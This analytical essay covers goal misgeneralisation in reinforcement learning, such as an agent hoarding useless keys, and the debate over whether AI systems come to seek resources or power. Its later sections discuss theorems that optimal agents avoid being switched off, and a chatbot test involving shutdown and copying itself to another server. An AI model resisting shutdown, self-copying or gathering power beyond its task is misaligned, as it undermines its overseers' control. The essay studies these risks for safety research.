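Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based the experiment on an idea Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. They adapted Heist, a computer-generated maze game in which the player has to find keys to coloured locks and steal the gem behind them (*Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*). In the new version, the maze holds only keys and chests. An agent picks up a key by walking onto it, and the key then appears in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. Walking onto a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent receives a reward for each chest it opens but not for collecting keys.

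The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The agent learned from the screen image using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy alongside a second output, the critic, that estimates the return. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Langosco and colleagues then stopped training the agent and put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues give the ratios of keys to chests but not the actual numbers, and they don't report how many keys the agent collected in an average game.

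Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) and reported its exact settings. Their mazes were 13 squares wide, with walls on about a quarter of the squares, and each game ended after 128 steps or once the agent had opened as many chests as the keys allowed.

| Mazes | Keys | Chests | Keys the agent can use | Surplus keys |
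|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, training | Half as many as chests | Twice as many as keys | All | None |
| Langosco and colleagues, test | Twice as many as chests | Half as many as keys | Half | Half |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training | 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, test | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The measure of over-collecting was the average number of keys an agent carried. There were only three chests to open, so an agent carrying more than three keys had probably put too much effort into finding them. The 2025 agents also over-collected by this measure, so the original result was not limited to one program.

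The number of keys carried is still a rough guide, because agents pick up some keys that happen to lie on their route. A maze of this size has about 127 open squares, so ten keys cover about one in thirteen. An agent that crosses 40 different squares on its way to the chests would pick up about three keys by accident. A fairer measure would be how many more keys the agent takes than a player seeking only chests would pick up in the same maze.

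### Why the reward couldn't correct it

In a training maze with three keys and ten chests, an agent that follows the rule "get every key" and an agent that follows the rule "get as many keys as I can use" both collect three keys. If they take the same route, they open the same chests at the same times and earn the same return, so the reward doesn't favour either rule. In a test maze with ten keys and three chests, the first agent collects ten keys and the second collects three.

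A surplus of keys also can't develop partway through a training game. Opening a chest removes one key and one chest, so a maze that starts with seven more chests than keys still has seven more at the end. The agent therefore never sees a key it can't use, unless walls cut off some of the chests.

This explains why training allowed the agent to learn "get every key", but not why it learned that rule rather than the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys is a less sparse target than opening chests. The rule is also simpler, because the agent doesn't have to compare two counts to follow it.

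Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if, in a new environment, it still acts capably but gets a low reward because it appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the problem as an AI model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. In Keys and Chests the reward was correct and the agent scored poorly on it, unlike the CoastRunners boat, which scored very well on a faulty reward.

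To make "acts capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through a maze. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. If the path is more probable under the first explanation, the agent counts as goal-directed. In a simple grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after the start had moved. They didn't apply the test to Keys and Chests.

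### What the surplus costs

Keys have no price, so the only cost of collecting too many is time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the return for a maze in which the agent opens its chests on steps s₁, s₂ and s₃ as

γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + γ^(s₃−1)

with γ = 0.999. Suppose that a test maze has ten keys and three chests, and that an agent which takes only the three nearest keys can open the chests on steps 20, 30 and 40.

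| Plan | Chests opened on steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Take three keys and open all the chests | 20, 30, 40 | 2.91 |
| Open two chests, spend 50 steps on surplus keys, open the last | 20, 30, 90 | 2.87 |
| Spend 50 extra steps taking every key, then open the chests | 70, 80, 90 | 2.77 |
| Spend 100 extra steps taking every key, then open the chests | 120, then time runs out | 0.89 |

Taking all ten keys first reduces the return by about 5% if the agent still has time to open every chest. Putting off only the last chest, which is closer to what Langosco and colleagues describe, reduces it by less than 2%. The loss becomes serious when the detour leaves too little time to open the chests, as in the bottom row, where it reaches about 70%.

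Surplus collecting may not always count as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires "low reward", but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define that term. It would be odd to say that an agent's reward is low when it gets 95% of the best possible return, even if it also picks up seven useless keys.

Langosco and colleagues report that the average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training. They don't say how many chests the agent could open in each, so some of that drop could reflect fewer openable chests in the test mazes. The 2025 version avoids this problem because the agent can open at most three chests in either kind of maze.

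### Adding the missing mazes

If the agent over-collects because it never saw surplus keys in training, adding mazes that have them should help. Langosco and colleagues tried a similar remedy in a companion experiment on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places after training, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

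Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with a specially designed algorithm learned to go for the coin after it trained further in the changed levels without any information about reward.

In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed mazes with ten keys and three chests into training, in proportions from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agents misgeneralised until these mazes made up about 10% of the total.

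One reason may be that surplus keys reduce the reward only slightly. If over-collecting loses an agent 0.14 in each key-rich maze, as in the third row of the table above, and 1% of mazes are key-rich, taking every key loses it only about 0.0014 per game on average, so training gives it little incentive to stop. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was nearly always in one corner of a maze. Those agents lost the entire reward if they missed the cheese, yet they too needed the cheese to be elsewhere in about 10% of mazes.

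The researchers then tried choosing the training mazes by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible in that maze. A maze where the agent wastes time on keys has high regret, so the program selects it more often. They calculated the best return exactly by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each maze. With these exact figures, their most flexible method prevented misgeneralisation even when only one training maze in 100,000 started out key-rich.

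When the program had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past games, the same method did worse than ordinary training. The agents collected too many keys and rarely did well in key-rich mazes, so the program had few good games to estimate from and underestimated how much better they could have done.

Agents trained only on mazes with many keys did poorly when keys were scarce. This suggests that they learned habits suited to their training mazes, not a general understanding of what keys are for.

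### A preference for keys, or a habit of walking to things

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but they acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour. The agent might walk to whatever object is nearest, which is usually a key in a maze with many keys and few chests. Or it might have learned to collect all the keys first and then go to the chests.

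The inventory episodes suggest that the agent was drawn to things that look like keys rather than to possessing keys, since it already had the ones on display. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed up that result. A learned "preference for keys" could likewise be a preference for a certain colour or outline.

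Giving an agent that already carries enough keys a choice of objects would help to separate the explanations:

| Choice | Prefers keys | Goes to the nearest object | Takes only the keys it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest nearby, key far away | Key | Chest | Chest |
| Key nearby, chest far away | Key | Key | Chest |
| Useless new object nearby, key far away | Key | New object | Neither |

Varying the distances would show how strongly the agent prefers keys. An agent that passes an open route to a chest and walks thirty steps for a useless key has a much stronger preference than one that makes a two-step detour. Researchers could also check whether the critic's estimate rises when the agent picks up a surplus key, though the critic's estimates don't always match the policy's behavior. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the end wall, but when Langosco and colleagues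 made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

The closest available evidence comes from the original Heist game, where the agent must take a blue key, then a green one, then a red one to reach the gem. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a test of an agent that had mastered this game. The test maze was cross-shaped and had no locks, with the gem and the three keys in separate arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

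This comes close to a test in which a resource becomes useless while the trained policy stays fixed. The screen showed that the locks were missing, so the agent had the information it needed to ignore the keys. Nearness is also unlikely to explain the collecting, because the author varied how far along its arm each object lay. However, an agent trained on Heist learns a fixed order of steps, and it may simply have been carrying out the first one.

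The network's activations support that interpretation. They were strongly negative early in a game and rose as the agent collected each object. Adding a constant to all the activations in one layer, which made them more like those from later in the game, switched the agent to the green key in up to 94% of trials. The change altered the agent's target, but the agent could still find its way around the maze. It seems to have chosen its target based more on how far it was through a sequence than on a fixed preference for blue keys. These results come mostly from one saved version of a small network, and the Keys and Chests agent had no set order to learn.

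Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show that maze agents can also have fairly stable preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 games for each pair. For each agent, they scored every object and used the scores to predict held-out choices. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object about 90% of the time. Agents that always walked to the nearest object would have split their choices roughly evenly across random mazes.

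The same method would suit Keys and Chests, with the number of keys the agent holds as an extra variable. If a key's score fell once the agent had enough keys, the agent would be responding to their usefulness, but if the score stayed the same, the agent would be seeking keys out of habit.

*Institutional AI* (2026) cites Keys and Chests as evidence of "spontaneous goal emergence". The agents received no reward for keys, but training did favour collecting them, because every key in a training maze could open a chest. The agents did not learn when to stop collecting.

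Such habits can outlast the training that produced them. Some of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then on another, and afterwards they still favoured features of the first. But the second round of training didn't include the old object, so pursuing it had never lowered their reward. To find out how persistent the key-collecting habit is, researchers would have to train an agent that over-collects keys in mazes where surplus keys reduce its reward.

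## Do the games show that a drive for resources must be built in?

The Keys and Chests agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use, although nobody had rewarded them for keys. Researchers have long disagreed about whether machines could come to seek resources or power without a designer building in that drive.

### The view that someone has to supply the drive

In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador and AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people expect machines to want power because humans do. Intelligence helped individual primates become dominant and have more offspring as they evolved, so people tend to confuse intelligence with dominance. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as only the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal. They argue that it doesn't create a drive for domination, any more than horns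 do. Animals got their survival instincts from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so they conclude that the intelligence of AI systems can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun see Asian elephants as one sign that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The females are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

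The psychologist Steven Pinker applies the argument to resources as well. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he writes that human reasoning comes with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources" because natural selection is competitive. A designed system needn't have those goals. *The Selfish Machine* describes the optimists' conclusion that humans might have to fear an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not one they made themselves.

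Rewarding an agent for collecting resources looks a lot like building in a drive for them. OpenAI rewarded its Dota agents for gold, so Zador and LeCun could say that the agents farmed because their designers had built in a drive for gold. These agents are therefore weak evidence that resource-seeking arises without such a reward. Agents with no reward for resources, such as OpenAI's win-only teams, AlphaZero and the last Generals.io agent, are a better test.

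Pinker also uses game-playing programs as evidence. He writes that they fail at the slightest change in the scoring rules and that none has made a move towards taking over the lab. The first point was reasonable in 2018, and DeepMind trained AlphaZero afresh for each variant of chess. The second point is weak, because a program whose only actions are game moves has no way to take over a lab, whatever it has learned to seek.

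### The view that resources help with almost any goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, trace the opposite view to Stephen Omohundro's work of 2008 and Nick Bostrom's of 2012. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things, such as resources and staying in operation, are useful for so many different final goals that many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent trying to prove a hard theorem might seek more computers, and so might an agent trying to cure a disease.

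Turner and colleagues give an example from Atari, where avoiding death helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one that is only curious. They cite the 2018 curiosity experiments for the second case. Both sides of the dispute therefore use game agents as evidence, but only as passing illustrations.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton similarly argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will see that it needs to survive. Hinton had been describing a test of a chatbot. The article points out that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, told it that it was about to be shut down, and spelled out how it might copy itself to another server. These instructions may explain much of its behaviour, which leaves the same kind of doubt as rewarding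 an agent for gold.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner and colleagues formalize part of the convergence thesis mathematically. They keep an environment's rules fixed, vary the reward, and ask which action is best for most rewards.

Suppose an agent can go left, where it is switched off, or right, where it can walk to any of three rooms and stay there. These four final states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. With γ = 1, only the final state matters. Going left is best only when the switched-off state has the reward 4, which happens in 6 of the 24 possible orders. Going right is best in the other 18.

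The proof starts with any reward that makes left the better choice and swaps the reward of the switched-off state with that of one of the rooms, which makes right the better choice. Every reward that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so rewards that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the best result an agent can get from it, averaged over many possible rewards. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with one possible ending has a power of 1/2, a state with two has 2/3, and a state with three has 3/4. They apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man without its score. A player that runs into a ghost is stuck with one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most rewards, even though most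 of them look nothing like the real score.

The theorem has several conditions, and they limit what it can say about trained agents.

- It describes optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The StarCraft agents of 2017 were nowhere near optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the theory to policies that fall short of the best return by no more than a set margin.
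- The larger set of outcomes has to contain a copy of the smaller one, and irregular randomness in an environment can break that match. The most widely applicable results also require γ = 1.
- "Most rewards" counts every rearrangement of a reward equally. Designers don't pick rewards by shuffling them, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

The theorem is also about keeping options open, which isn't quite the same as gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

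More power isn't always worth having, either. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a state with three possible endings and a state with only two of them. The first gives the agent more power, but for two-thirds of random rewards it is a detour, so the second is the better choice. The worker rush in microRTS is similar, since a bigger economy would have given those agents more options than they needed.

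### Which goals count as "most goals"?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory, the study of rational choice. Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires, where each way the world might turn out has an independent score. Given any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

Gallow still finds three biases. When there are more than two actions, the agent leans towards those that leave less to chance. The expected score of an action with many possible results is an average, so it tends to be middling, and an action with one sure result is therefore more often the best (and more often the worst). The agent also leans towards preserving its own desires and towards choices that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources.

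This conflicts less with Turner and colleagues than it seems to. At the fork, going right is usually better because the agent can pick its room afterwards. If a die picked the room instead, Gallow's agent would be as likely to go left as right. Resources can matter in the same way, by giving an agent more choices later, as gold does when it buys workers, soldiers or buildings. A fourth key in a maze with three chests adds no choices.

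The assumption of independent scores is questionable, because an agent that likes one outcome will probably like similar outcomes too. When critics objected to this way of choosing desires in an online discussion of a draft, Gallow asked which probabilities they would use instead. I think that is a fair question, because we can't say what most goals favour without some way to weigh the goals.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different problem for Bostrom's argument, which depends on the idea that resources promote an agent's goals. The paper argues that such arguments need an account of what promoting a goal is. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely. Games suit that account unusually well, because researchers can measure how much an extra rook raises the chance of winning. But even in games, whether an action promotes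 a goal depends on what the action is compared with. Picking up a key makes opening a chest more likely than standing still does, but not more likely than walking to the chest with a key already in hand.

### Searching for the reward a forager needs

Zador and LeCun argue that drives came from evolution and that intelligence has none of its own. Two sets of experiments complicate this argument by testing which drives a process like evolution would supply, and why.

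In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put a simulated forager on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The forager's fitness, their stand-in for reproductive success, rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the forager couldn't eat when it was thirsty. After drinking, it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

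The forager learned from a reward, and the reward didn't have to match its fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 different rewards, let foragers learn with each one for lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and compared how much fitness they gained. This was the best reward:

| Forager's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
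| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The forager was hungry nearly all the time, and while hungry it lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. A drink kept thirst away for about ten steps on average, so at 0.04 a step it saved the forager roughly 0.4, a little less than it gained from a meal. With much larger penalties, foragers spent less time thirsty but ate too little.

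Water in this experiment is like gold in Dota. It is useful only for what it makes possible, yet the search attached a reward to it. A forager rewarded only for food would also have to drink to keep eating, so water would be useful even without its own reward. The extra reward helped a slow learner make use of water sooner.

A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, shows the learner's limits more clearly. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It couldn't see the worm until it got there, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird planned with a model that ignored where it had already looked, so it expected food in places that were empty.

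| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| For eating and for doing things it hadn't done recently | 408.7 |

In the best reward, the weight on doing something new was more than six times the weight on eating. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. They quote Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best if it cared only about how many descendants it had. Without that understanding, it does better if it also values eating and sex.

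If human drives arose in this way, we have a drive for resources partly because resources were useful to our ancestors. That weakens the inference from "machines didn't evolve" to "machines won't seek resources", because a better learner could do without the reward for water but would still need to drink. The experiments also support Zador and LeCun on one point, since a built-in reward can keep an agent seeking water after it stops being useful, which an understanding of water wouldn't do.

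However, the search differed from evolution because Singh and colleagues chose what counted as fitness and which features a reward could depend on. In the first experiment, it could find only rewards that depended on hunger and thirst. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a design closer to nature, in which agents inherit a reward from a parent, and their age and energy determine whether they die or reproduce.

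### Capture the Flag: rewards tuned by winning

DeepMind used a similar idea in a far more demanding game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Teams of two try to take the flag from the enemy base and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they hold and is sent back to their own base.

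An agent rewarded only for the result of the game learned nothing. Two aimless teams will usually capture no flags and draw, which may be why self-play didn't help here as it did in Dota. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents for 13 kinds of event, but let the sizes of those rewards change during training.

| Event | Points in the standard game | Direction of the adjustable reward |
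|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 | Positive |
| Teammate capturing the flag | 5 | Positive |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 | Positive |
| Picking up the flag | 1 | Positive |
| Opponents capturing the flag | 0 | Negative |
| Being tagged | 0 | Negative |

Thirty agents trained together, each with its own rewards. From time to time, the program compared two agents and, if one was clearly weaker, replaced its policy and rewards with copies of the stronger one's. The program then occasionally raised or lowered the copied rewards by 20%. Rewards that helped agents win spread through the group.

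The best agents became stronger than skilled human players, while a self-play agent with the standard points levelled off below them. These agents differed in several ways, so a test without opponents, in which pairs of agents fetched flags, gives a cleaner comparison. Agents with the standard points brought back 14 flags per match, compared with 23 for otherwise identical agents with adjustable rewards.

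Over the training run, the reward for picking up the enemy flag started high and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Picking up a flag is the closest this game comes to acquiring a resource, and it is worth little unless the player carries the flag home. A large reward for it seems to have helped mainly agents early in training. Goodfriend's microRTS agent likewise received its reward for harvesting only early in training.

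Jaderberg and colleagues decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, and changes of 20% can't turn a positive reward into a negative one. Selection therefore determined only the size of each reward. OpenAI's designers chose both the sign and the size of the reward for gold by hand. They presumably rewarded gold because they knew it helped to win, so the reward suggests that their learner needed help, not that gold would otherwise have been worthless to it.

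### Are the rules themselves a built-in drive?

A sceptic can accept all the results from agents rewarded only for winning and still object that designers built the drive into the game's rules instead of the reward. StarCraft's makers decided that soldiers would require minerals, so an agent has to gather minerals to win. Its gathering may therefore reflect the makers' choices and be only weak evidence about intelligence.

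In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, for example, a forager ate from two boxes and did best by running back and forth between them. This was better than waiting beside one box because the experimenters had chosen how quickly an open box closed with that result in mind.

The usual reply is that this concedes the main point. If useful resources are enough to make an agent gather them, nobody has to build in the drive, and the world outside games also contains things with many uses, such as money and energy. Agents also gathered less when the rules gave them less reason to. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, for instance, the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers learned to climb them.

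But the reply doesn't show how often the world resembles StarCraft. In a strategy game, a larger army is nearly always useful, and an opponent punishes whoever falls behind. Many ordinary tasks have neither feature. A robot that has to deliver one parcel needs enough charge to get there and would gain little from a second battery. Each game also tests only a few goals, usually just winning, while the convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals.

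### What each side would have to show

Supporters of the convergence thesis would need to keep the game world fixed and vary the agent's goal. Researchers could train several hundred agents in a game like Crafter, each with a different goal that doesn't mention materials, and count how many gather more than their goal requires. They would have to include some goals that an agent can finish, and use both random goals and ones that people might actually assign. Repeating the test with materials that have fewer uses would show how much the result depends on the game's rules.

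The Generals.io agent, which was rewarded only for winning, is a counterexample to the claim that agents gather only what designers reward. People who think a drive for resources must be built in could more defensibly claim that an agent gathers only as much as its goal requires, so whoever controls the goal also controls the gathering. The surplus keys count against this claim, at least for small networks with narrow training. To defend it, they would need to show that more capable agents stop when they have enough, including in situations their training didn't cover.

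Pinker also argues that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a system clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to flood a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. The circling CoastRunners boat shows that an agent can do well on one measure while ignoring everything else. But its reward included none of the other things its designers cared about, so it had no conflicting goals to balance. A fairer test would put the competing goals in the reward, or in instructions the agent can understand, and see whether it still gathers too many resources.

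Neither kind of experiment would settle whether agents would take resources from people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. Researchers can't find out from chess, StarCraft or Generals.io, because these games are zero-sum. They would need a shared world in which two agents have unrelated goals and there are enough resources for both. If one agent still took the other's resources, without a reward for doing so or a contest to win, that would be much better evidence for the worry than any result from a strategy game.
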